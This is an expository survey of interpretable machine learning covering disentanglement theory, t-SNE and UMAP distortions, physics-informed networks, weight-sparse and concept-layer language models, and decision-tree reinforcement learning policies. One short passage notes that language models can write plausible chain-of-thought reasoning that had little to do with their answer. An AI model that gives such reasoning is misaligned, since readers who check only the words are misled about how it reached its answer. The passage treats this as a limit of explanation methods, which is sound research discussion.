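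Without labels, a builder has to constrain the model in some other way. The builder can make each internal variable follow a separate factor, reduce the data to a picture that people can look at, or make the model obey a known physical law.

### One variable for each factor

A network's representation is disentangled if a change in one underlying factor changes only one of the network's internal variables. For pictures of a single shape, one variable might change with the shape's size and another with its brightness. The usual tool is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. Training also pushes those numbers to be statistically independent, in the hope that each will represent a different factor.

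Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data. Suppose size s and brightness b vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. Now define two new variables:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Plotted on a graph, the values of s and b form a round cloud that looks the same after the rotation, so u and v also follow independent bell curves. A program that converts u and v back to s and b before drawing will produce the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as one that starts from s and b. But raising u makes the shape both larger and brighter. A method given only the pictures cannot determine which pair of variables is the true one, however many pictures it has.

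The problem also arises with other distributions, because one can stretch any independent, continuous factors into bell curves, rotate them and stretch them back. The theorem shows that there are always infinitely many such alternatives in which every variable depends on every factor.

Real data might still have structure that favours the right answer, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Computing these scores requires the true factors, so a user without labels cannot tell which runs turned out well. Using the settings that had scored best on another dataset and another measure did little better than choosing settings at random.

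### Assumptions that give a unique answer

A model is identifiable if the data determine its variables, except for their order and individual scales. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists assumptions that researchers have used to achieve this: extra information about each case, limits on how the variables can combine to produce the data, and sparsity. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits recent breakthroughs to the extra information, such as labels.

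Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, manage without labels, and they allow the factors to be correlated. They prove that a method can recover the factors under two main conditions, plus a technical limit on how the factors interact:

- Perpendicular effects: small changes in different factors move the observation in directions at right angles to each other.
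- Free combination: every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others.

Their example is the position of a ball on a field. One can describe it by its distances along and across the field, or by its distance and angle from the centre. In either description, changing one value moves the ball at right angles to the direction it moves when the other changes. But on a rectangular field, the ball can reach its greatest distance from the centre only at the four corners, so the range of possible distances depends on the angle. The conditions therefore favour the distances along and across the field.

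The same reasoning rules out the rotated variables if size and brightness have fixed limits. Their possible values then fill a rectangle, and after the rotation an extreme value of u allows only one value of v. Bell curves have no limits, so the original example remains unsolvable. For independent factors without limits, Simon and colleagues' proof requires that at most one factor follow a bell curve.

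Their experiments on artificial data support the theory: penalizing non-perpendicular effects often led to almost perfect recovery. VAEs already tend towards perpendicular effects. When the team removed this tendency, a disentanglement score on pictures of simple solids fell from 0.53 to 0.18. On flat shapes the score was only 0.19 even with the tendency, so satisfying the theory approximately may not be enough.

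Recovering the underlying variables is even harder from real measurements. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a light tunnel with five known inputs: the brightness of red, green and blue lamps and the angles of two polarising filters. They tested three methods that use extra information, such as which images came from runs where someone had shifted one input. None recovered the inputs consistently. One method's estimates had an average correlation with the true inputs of 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones, probably because of noise in the lamps and camera. An ordinary network trained with labels could read the inputs from the images, so the images contained enough information to recover them.

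In 2021 Rudin and colleagues reported that disentanglement without labels worked only on simple images such as faces or single objects. On photographs of house numbers, one system found pen-like strokes instead of digits. They also asked how to evaluate the results in a field like metamaterials, where the true concepts are unknown. Researchers now understand much better the conditions under which a unique answer exists, but a materials scientist still cannot check whether unknown factors meet those conditions. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that newer tools have this problem too. Sparse autoencoders, which split a trained network's activity into features, can find very different concepts in the same data when only the random seed changes.

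### Flattening data into a picture

Dimension reduction replaces the many measurements for each case with two coordinates, so that people can see the whole dataset on a page. Rudin and colleagues count it as interpretable machine learning because the limit of two dimensions is an interpretability constraint. This reduction distorts the distances between cases. At most three points can all be the same distance apart on a flat page, and a biologist may want to plot thousands of cells using the activity of thousands of genes.

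Every method therefore loses some of the data's structure. Global methods are designed to preserve the overall layout, including the distances between far-apart points, while local methods are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours together.

| Method | What it tries to preserve | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| PCA (principal component analysis) | The directions in which the data vary most | Clusters overlap |
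| t-SNE | Each point's nearest neighbours | Distances between clusters mean little |
| UMAP | Nearest neighbours, usually from a starting layout that reflects the whole dataset | Continuous shapes break into pieces |
| PaCMAP | Nearest neighbours and the distances between some points that are not neighbours | It still needs a good measure of distance to begin with |

On images of handwritten digits, PCA leaves the ten digits overlapping but shows roughly which ones differ most. UMAP, PaCMAP and t-SNE separate the digits, but t-SNE keeps less of the overall layout than the other two.

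t-SNE works like this:

1. For each point, turn the distances to all other points into probabilities of being its neighbour. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count.
2. Place the points on the page and calculate similar probabilities from their positions there.
3. Move the points to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

These probabilities are relative, so adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change them. Suppose the distances are 1 within each of two groups and 2 between them, so the groups are clearly separate. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The groups are then barely separate, but t-SNE draws the same picture as before.

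Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this fact in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that nobody can judge from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data cluster. For a real dataset of 2,638 cells, they constructed a counterpart that had hardly any separation between clusters but produced almost the same plot. The counterpart kept the order of the distances, so the groups were still present but very faint. They also showed that adding one point at the centre of some datasets can destroy the clusters in the plot.

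#### False clusters

Poorly chosen settings can also create false clusters. Rudin and colleagues show this by using several methods to flatten a three-dimensional scan of a mammoth skeleton. With poor settings, t-SNE and UMAP put parts of the animal in the wrong places and split connected bones into separate clusters. These errors are easy to see because people know what a mammoth looks like. A biologist looking at a plot of cells has no known shape to compare it with, and might spend months studying a new "cell type" that the method created.

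In a dataset from the developing human forebrain, cells change gradually along a continuous path, but *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that t-SNE and especially UMAP broke the path into fragments. UMAP plots can also differ between runs with the same settings. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), one plot of fibre tracts seemed to split a class in two, while another did not.

#### The dispute in biology

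Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that biologists should stop using such plots to explore their data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. Typically, fewer than about 14 of the 30 matched. They also wrote a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant plot preserved distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

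They added that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That overstates the requirement, because the figure matches a standard formula for how many dimensions are always enough. A particular dataset may need far fewer, though rarely as few as two.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures were based on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They predicted each cell's type from its nearest neighbours on the plot. The predictions were right for more than 90% of cells with t-SNE and UMAP, but for fewer than 62% with PCA or the elephant. The original studies had defined the cell types partly by clustering, which could have favoured plots that show clusters, so the team repeated the test on simulated cells with known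 types and reached the same conclusion.

Both sides accept that the plots distort distances and advise against using the coordinates in later calculations. They disagree about whether biologists should look at the plots to get ideas. Lause and colleagues have the stronger argument about the elephant, since a plot that keeps most cells beside others of their type is not arbitrary. But they also found that cell types looked more separate on the plots than in the original data, and took this as a sign that the original distances were unreliable. Given Bergam and colleagues' proof, the plots could equally be exaggerating the separation.

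de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, defend the plots as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means. Their examples include unexpected clusters of retracted papers and duplicated samples that a plot made obvious. The 21 authors include Kobak and the main developer of UMAP, Leland McInnes, so this is not a neutral verdict, but the advice fits the evidence. A false cluster does little harm if the biologist checks it in the original data before acting on it.

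In 2021 Rudin and colleagues listed three open problems: how to preserve more of the original structure, how to choose the settings automatically, and how to explain what the two coordinates mean. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that any method limited to a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbours for almost all datasets, so better methods can only reduce the distortion. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that displays the distortion, so users can see where a plot is unreliable. Choosing settings still requires judgement, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes how changing a single t-SNE setting moves the picture from separate clusters to connected ones.

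### Networks that obey a law

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns from an equation and may need no measurements at all. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the method with the equation

f′(t) = a f(t) + bt + c

Here f′(t) is the rate at which f changes at time t, and a, b and c are known constants. Suppose f is the temperature of a cup of coffee in a room that starts at 20 degrees and warms by half a degree a minute. If the coffee loses a tenth of its excess heat each minute, then a = −0.1, b = 0.05 and c = 2.

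The builder trains a network g to stand in for f by minimising

(1/n) Σ (g′(tᵢ) − a g(tᵢ) − b tᵢ − c)² + (g(0) − 80)²

The first pair of brackets contains the residual, the amount by which the network breaks the law at time tᵢ. If the network gives 50 degrees after ten minutes, the law requires a rate of −5 + 0.5 + 2 = −2.5 degrees a minute. If the network's curve is falling by 3 degrees a minute at that time, the residual is −0.5 and its square is 0.25. The computer can calculate the slope g′ exactly from the network's weights. The last term makes the coffee start at 80 degrees, because the law alone allows any starting temperature. A builder who has measurements can add a term for them.

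Training often fails, and *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026) describes two common causes. The residuals are hard to minimise when an equation combines very fast and very slow changes or covers a long period. The average loss can also be low while the network badly breaks the law in a small region. For example, if the residual is 1 at ten points and 0 at the other 990, the average squared residual is only 0.01.

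A solution can have a small residual everywhere and still have a large error. For the coffee, a residual that never exceeds 0.01 degrees a minute keeps the predicted temperature within 0.1 degrees of the true one, because the cooling shrinks earlier errors. If a were +0.1, those errors would grow, and the same residual could produce an error of 40 degrees after an hour.

In 2021 Rudin and colleagues listed better training as an open problem, along with choosing which experiments to run and building known laws into models other than neural networks. Training is still a problem, and researchers disagree about the cause. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) attributes the failures to overfitting, which here would mean obeying the law at the training points but not between them. *Fp64 is all you need* (2025), which it cites, points instead to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

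#### Does obeying a law make a network interpretable?

Rudin and colleagues call these networks interpretable in the sense that they must follow the laws their builders supply. They add that physicists might find a model uninterpretable if it broke the known laws of a system. This fits their definition of interpretability as a constraint that depends on the domain. But the law is only a penalty term in the loss, so the trained network may still break it. Nobody can follow how the weights produce a temperature, so the network is neither simulatable nor decomposable in Lipton's terms.

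An engineer can check the network's output without understanding its weights by calculating the residual at any time, including times not used in training. This check may be enough when the network replaces a conventional equation solver, because the engineer already understands the law. But it can't detect errors in the law itself. For example, a network that satisfies the coffee equation perfectly will still give the wrong temperature for a cup that also loses heat by evaporation.

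Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits the data, works in the opposite direction. It starts with measurements and does not fix the form of the model in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classes it as simulatable. With good measurements of the coffee, it might find the exact solution:

f(t) = 15 + 0.5t + 65e^(−0.1t)

A person can evaluate this formula on a calculator and learn something from its terms. The last term shrinks toward zero, so the coffee eventually warms at the same rate as the room but stays 5 degrees cooler. The trained PINN might give the same temperatures, but it would not show this pattern directly.

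The search is slow, and a readable formula can be wrong. If the measurements cover only the first five minutes, a formula with t² in place of the exponential can match them to within a twentieth of a degree but would put the coffee at more than 600 degrees after an hour. A reader can see that the squared term grows without limit and reject the formula before making any prediction.

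## Can a large language model be built to be interpretable?

Language is the hardest case for the claim that black boxes are unnecessary. A short formula can describe how a cup of coffee cools, but nobody has found one that can write an essay or a working program. Nearly all the models that can do this are transformers, a type of neural network that often has billions of weights.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It updates these lists over many layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and small networks called MLPs transform each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the finished list by that token's weights. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next.

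People cannot follow a large language model's computation, partly because of its size and partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the computation readable by removing nearly all the weights. The company Guide Labs left the layers largely unchanged and split the final score into contributions from concepts.

### Removing most of the weights

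In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Having so few connections per neuron makes it harder for a model to spread one concept across many neurons.

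They then chose 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could still do it. The program froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) transformers that predicted code equally well.

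One circuit decides whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP computes two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the quotation began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
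3. The same head copies the second signal to the current position. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

These nodes do the task almost perfectly with everything else frozen. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance across the tasks.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

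Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They could only partly interpret the steps in the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

### Are the circuits faithful?

Jacob Drori replicated the main results but presented evidence in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) that the circuits may not match the model's true computations. This is possible because the pruning method searches for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers while the rest of the network is frozen, and those nodes might behave differently when the whole network is running. The circuit is therefore still a post-hoc explanation, though training made the model easier to explain. This objection applies less to the bracket experiment, because that experiment correctly predicted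 mistakes by the complete model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks and asked what single weights do across ordinary text. They tested a sample of nonzero MLP weights in four models:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".
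3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies. A good rule undoes at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of the text.
4. Test the best rule on new text.

| Model | Weights whose rule passed on one new sample | Weights whose rule passed reliably on ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
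| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable short description about sixfold, but even in the best model about 85% lacked one. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

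### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. They expect to narrow this gap, but they doubt that sparse models can ever be as efficient as dense ones or match the most capable models. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

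They suggest two ways to make the method useful despite this. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in stronger models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal numbers into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

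### A score made of concepts

Steerling-8B is much larger, with 8 billion weights. Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and offers it through Clarity, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) advertises as the first inherently interpretable AI platform. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the results below, which its own team reported in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

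The design extends the concept bottleneck from image classifiers to text. The concepts came from a language model, which tagged 44 million passages and produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 labels, nearly all for topics and the rest for tone and other properties. A smaller model then labelled all the passages in the training collection.

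A concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the score of each possible token y into three parts:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is how strongly labelled concept i is present, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ is the list of numbers the model has learned for that concept. Multiplying Kᵢ by W_y, the output weights for token y, gives the concept's effect on that token. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever neither set of concepts captures.

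Suppose the model is writing about a football match and the next token might be "goal". If the football concept has a strength of 0.9 and an effect of 3, it adds 2.7 to the token's score. Other labelled concepts might add 0.8, unlabelled concepts 1.1 and the residual 0.4, for a total of 5.0. Setting the football concept to zero in this layer lowers the token's score by exactly 2.7.

That exactness is easy to achieve because the residual is defined as the remainder, so the parts would add up to the score even if the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the sum would be almost useless if the residual accounted for most of the score. They therefore delete part of the residual at random during training, so that the model has to rely more on its concepts.

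#### Removing words from the input

A user can test which words in a prompt mattered by removing each one and measuring how much the score changes. In an ordinary language model, a prompt with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the change may show only how the model reacts to unusual input. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in tokens replaced by a special mask, so a prompt with a masked word resembles the inputs it was trained on.

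Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, which gradually changes the mask into the actual word and adds up the effects along the way. The training data contained masks and words but no mixtures of the two, so the intermediate inputs are less like the training data than the endpoints are. Integrated gradients also meets the two conditions of the impossibility theorems for SHAP and similar methods, so those theorems apply to it. Replacing a word with the mask and running the model again avoids both problems.

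Steerling-8B can also show training passages that resemble its output. These are found using a separate model's representations of the passages, and the team does not claim that they caused the output. Madsen and colleagues describe another 2026 design, PRISM, that links predictions to data more directly. It builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples, but it is much smaller than Steerling-8B.

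### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability for a particular kind of explanation, such as a list of concept contributions. The training procedure must produce models that meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it, within a stated tolerance.
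3. Validity: training has prepared the model for changes of that kind.
4. Interpretation: the description people read is an accurate account of what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The football concept could satisfy the first three conditions and fail the fourth. If its strength also depended on whether the text was about men or women, the 2.7 points would still be correct, but the name "football" would not fully describe their source. This is concept leakage, which occurred even in accurate models in the earlier X-ray experiments.

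The definition is more precise than Rudin's about what to test, but it lets builders choose the tolerance and the required share. It is also narrower, since Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable. A user can learn that the football concept raised the score of "goal", but not how the 32 ordinary transformer layers identified the text as being about football. In Rudin's terms, Steerling-8B is partially interpretable.

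### How much do the concepts explain?

Concepts account for 87.6% of the prediction in the base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions, by the team's measure, and the residual accounts for the rest. These figures include unlabelled concepts, so the share that people can read by name is smaller.

The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If labelled concepts add 5 to a score, unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, concepts of both kinds count for 90% of the contributions. But the total score is only 2, and removing the residual would halve it. In practice, when the team removed the residual from a smaller model, accuracy fell from 36% to about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning where guessing would score 25%.

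#### Do the labels make sense to people?

In a human study covering 100 concepts, nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but didn't see the label itself. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, judged 27% borderline, and judged the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic labels averaged 3.98, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and the labels of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

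The labels are therefore reasonable names for groups of passages. But the study did not test what the corresponding variables in Steerling-8B encode, so it cannot rule out leakage. To check the variables, the team had a language model rate how well each sampled concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept raised most. The average rating was about 3.8 out of 5, but a concept that raises tokens matching its name could still carry other information.

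Training also penalises linear overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, but the two sets can still share information in nonlinear ways. Even the measured linear overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training.

#### Changing the output

If the concepts work as intended, strengthening one should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues tested this for 72 concepts by adding the numbers that represent each concept inside the network, then had a language model rate the concept's presence and the quality of the writing. In the first version of the model, about a third of the concepts never became active, however much the team strengthened them. This version had not been trained with such changes, so it failed the validity condition for them.

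After extra training on such changes, the combined rating rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Editing concepts therefore works, but on this test it was no better than describing the concept in the prompt, which had scored 1.16 with the first version.

### How much ability does the concept layer cost?

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, the team trained smaller models with and without it, over roughly a thousandfold range of compute. Half of the models predicted the next token and half filled in hidden ones. For the next-token models, each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. The team concludes that interpretability worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Larger models also scored better on the team's measures of interpretability.

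Part of the steeper improvement comes from the fixed size of the concept library. The library takes up about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights but about 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models were at an unusual disadvantage. The trend still predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. The direct comparisons cover only smaller models, so the performance penalty at 8 billion weights is an estimate.

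Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. These are average scores in per cent:

| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction training, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
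| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower, which is the basis for the company's claim that it is within about 10%. Most people use models that have had instruction training, and after that training Steerling-8B is about 26% behind.

Interpretability is probably not the main reason for the model's lower scores. The team used less computing power, and it hid too many tokens late in training, which lowered some scores. The training data also included little mathematics and code. Later training repaired much of this damage.

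The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025 and were small even then. After instruction training, Steerling-8B solves 10% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, while the leading models of 2026 solve almost all of them. The results show that a concept layer can work in a moderately capable language model, but they don't show that such a model can replace the black boxes people now use for difficult work.

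### Explaining ordinary language models

People who need a stronger model must rely on post-hoc methods or on the model's own written reasoning. Madsen and colleagues argue that neither can guarantee faithful explanations, because ordinary training does not require the model to support them. There are still reasonable arguments for using each.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's internal numbers. If a probe can predict from those numbers whether a sentence is a question, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test this by erasing the information and checking whether the output changes. With a probe and this test, they can answer a specific question about a strong model using few resources, although they need another probe for each new concept.

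A sparse autoencoder describes each internal state of a trained model as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, and they have found features for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. But sparse autoencoders are sensitive to random seeds, as mentioned earlier, and Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which random versions of them matched trained ones on some tests. Madsen and colleagues' fixed library removes the sensitivity to seeds for labelled concepts, so models from the same Rashomon set would at least share those concepts. The unlabelled concepts are not fixed in this way. Like a sparse autoencoder's features, they come from reconstructing part of the network's internal state, although in Steerling-8B they also feed into the output.

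Similar tools can trace circuits through several layers, but they too can be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one of them on a small artificial model whose workings are known. The tool could represent a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step calculations. This matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model reached its answer.

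Researchers may not need a learned dictionary to trace sparse circuits in a language model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models describe the computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. This helps post-hoc analysis because the neurons are part of the model, so they meet Madsen and colleagues' nativeness condition without any special training.

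In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) get sparse connections from a trained model by replacing a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. On several tasks, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from competing methods. They replaced one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights and, after some further training, all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the much smaller GPT-2. The product only approximates the original weights, so errors remain, but the method avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to train a sparse model from scratch.

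Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this chain of thought, including in models far stronger than Steerling-8B. A model computes each new token from the text so far, so the written steps can be part of the computation. The model may have to write down an intermediate result that it needs but cannot work out in one pass. A user can change that result and check whether the answer changes.

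However, models can write plausible reasoning that had little to do with their answer. Even when changing a step changes the answer, the model may have used that step in a way the text does not describe. A concept called "football" has the same problem if it also carries information about gender. In both cases, the explanation looks correct to a reader who checks only the words.

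## How can a reinforcement learning policy be learned in a readable form?

Most of the models discussed so far make a single prediction about a case. A program that sets insulin doses or steers a car makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. In reinforcement learning, such a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Researchers have applied this method to games, robots, and the treatment of sepsis, epilepsy and diabetes. The result is usually a deep neural network that nobody can follow.

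### Balancing a pole

A common test problem is cart-pole, a simulation in which a pole stands on a moving cart and the agent has to keep it from falling. It illustrates the basic terms:

- The state describes the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the velocity of the pole's tip.
- An action is a choice open to the agent, here pushing the cart left or right.
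- The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 point for every time step that the pole stays up.
- A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action.
- An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Even a small neural network for this task has thousands of weights. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a decision tree with four paths instead:

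| The pole is turning | The pole leans | Push the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left |
| Left | Right | Right |
| Right | Left | Left |
| Right | Right | Right |

Pushing the cart left makes the pole swing to the right, so all four paths amount to pushing the cart towards the side where the pole leans. The tree still has a test for which way the pole is turning because its two halves differ slightly, presumably in their cut-off angles.

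Rudin and colleagues show another decision tree for the cart-pole task that treats left and right differently, although the task is symmetrical. They note that the task has many reasonable policies. A readable policy therefore shows what one agent does, which may not be what the task requires.

### No table of right answers

CART and GOSDT, the tree-building algorithms described earlier, need a table of cases with known outcomes, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. When the pole falls, the data don't show which of the last fifty pushes was the mistake. The reward may also come long after the action that earned it, as when a self-driving car is rewarded only when it reaches its destination.

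The data also depend on the policy, because an agent encounters only the states its actions lead to. A policy that drops the pole within ten steps collects no data on how to keep it up for a hundred.

Neural networks are trained despite this through many small adjustments. A policy gradient method runs the agent, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and changes the weights to make those actions slightly more likely. A tree does not allow such small changes. Moving a cut-off either leaves a state on the same branch or sends it down a different one, and a new question at the top can redirect every state.

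### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Training a network and explaining it afterwards would be easier than learning a readable policy, but the explanation may go untested. Researchers have often used saliency maps of the screen to explain agents that play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers with a total of 46 claims about agents that were based on such maps. Only three of the claims had support from a further experiment.

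They then tested three claims of this kind by changing the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel and send the ball through it. Maps that highlight the tunnel suggest that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, the tunnel should stay highlighted wherever it is. But when they moved the wall sideways, the highlighting weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other.

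In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The team replaced it with scores that were frozen, random or counting down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, yet the maps stayed much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it or which changes would reduce its reward the most. Measurements also showed no consistent relationship between how close enemies were to the player and how strongly the maps highlighted them, contrary to the team's impression that closer enemies were highlighted more. Moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on the highlighting.

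These experiments cover one type of agent in two games. They also don't establish whether the Breakout agent never learned to aim at tunnels, or did learn but the map didn't show it. Either way, the map alone was not enough to support the claim. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

### Copying a network into a tree

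One way to get a readable policy is distillation, in which a decision tree learns to imitate a trained network. The network can label any state with an action, so it supplies the training labels that reinforcement learning otherwise lacks.

The simplest version records what the network does while it plays and fits a tree to those records. Suppose the network always keeps the pole within two degrees of upright. The tree will make small mistakes, and one of them may let the pole lean by five degrees. The tree has no training data for that state, so it is likely to make a worse mistake next. DAgger instead lets the tree act and labels the states it reaches with the network's actions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of imitation methods, found that the simple version did worse than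 DAgger.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAgger with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Train a neural network to do the task well. Record the states it passes through and its actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the latest tree act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the network would have taken, and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
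4. Give each state a weight, which is the value of the network's action minus the value of the worst action.
5. Draw a new sample in which states with larger weights appear more often, and fit a new tree to it using CART.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep the tree that performs best.

If the two pushes in cart-pole have action values of 10 and 9.9, the state's weight is 0.1, because the wrong push loses almost no reward. If the values are 10 and 2, perhaps because the pole is about to fall, the weight is 8. The second state is then 80 times as likely to appear in the sample, so training fits the tree's few questions mainly to states where a mistake loses a lot of reward.

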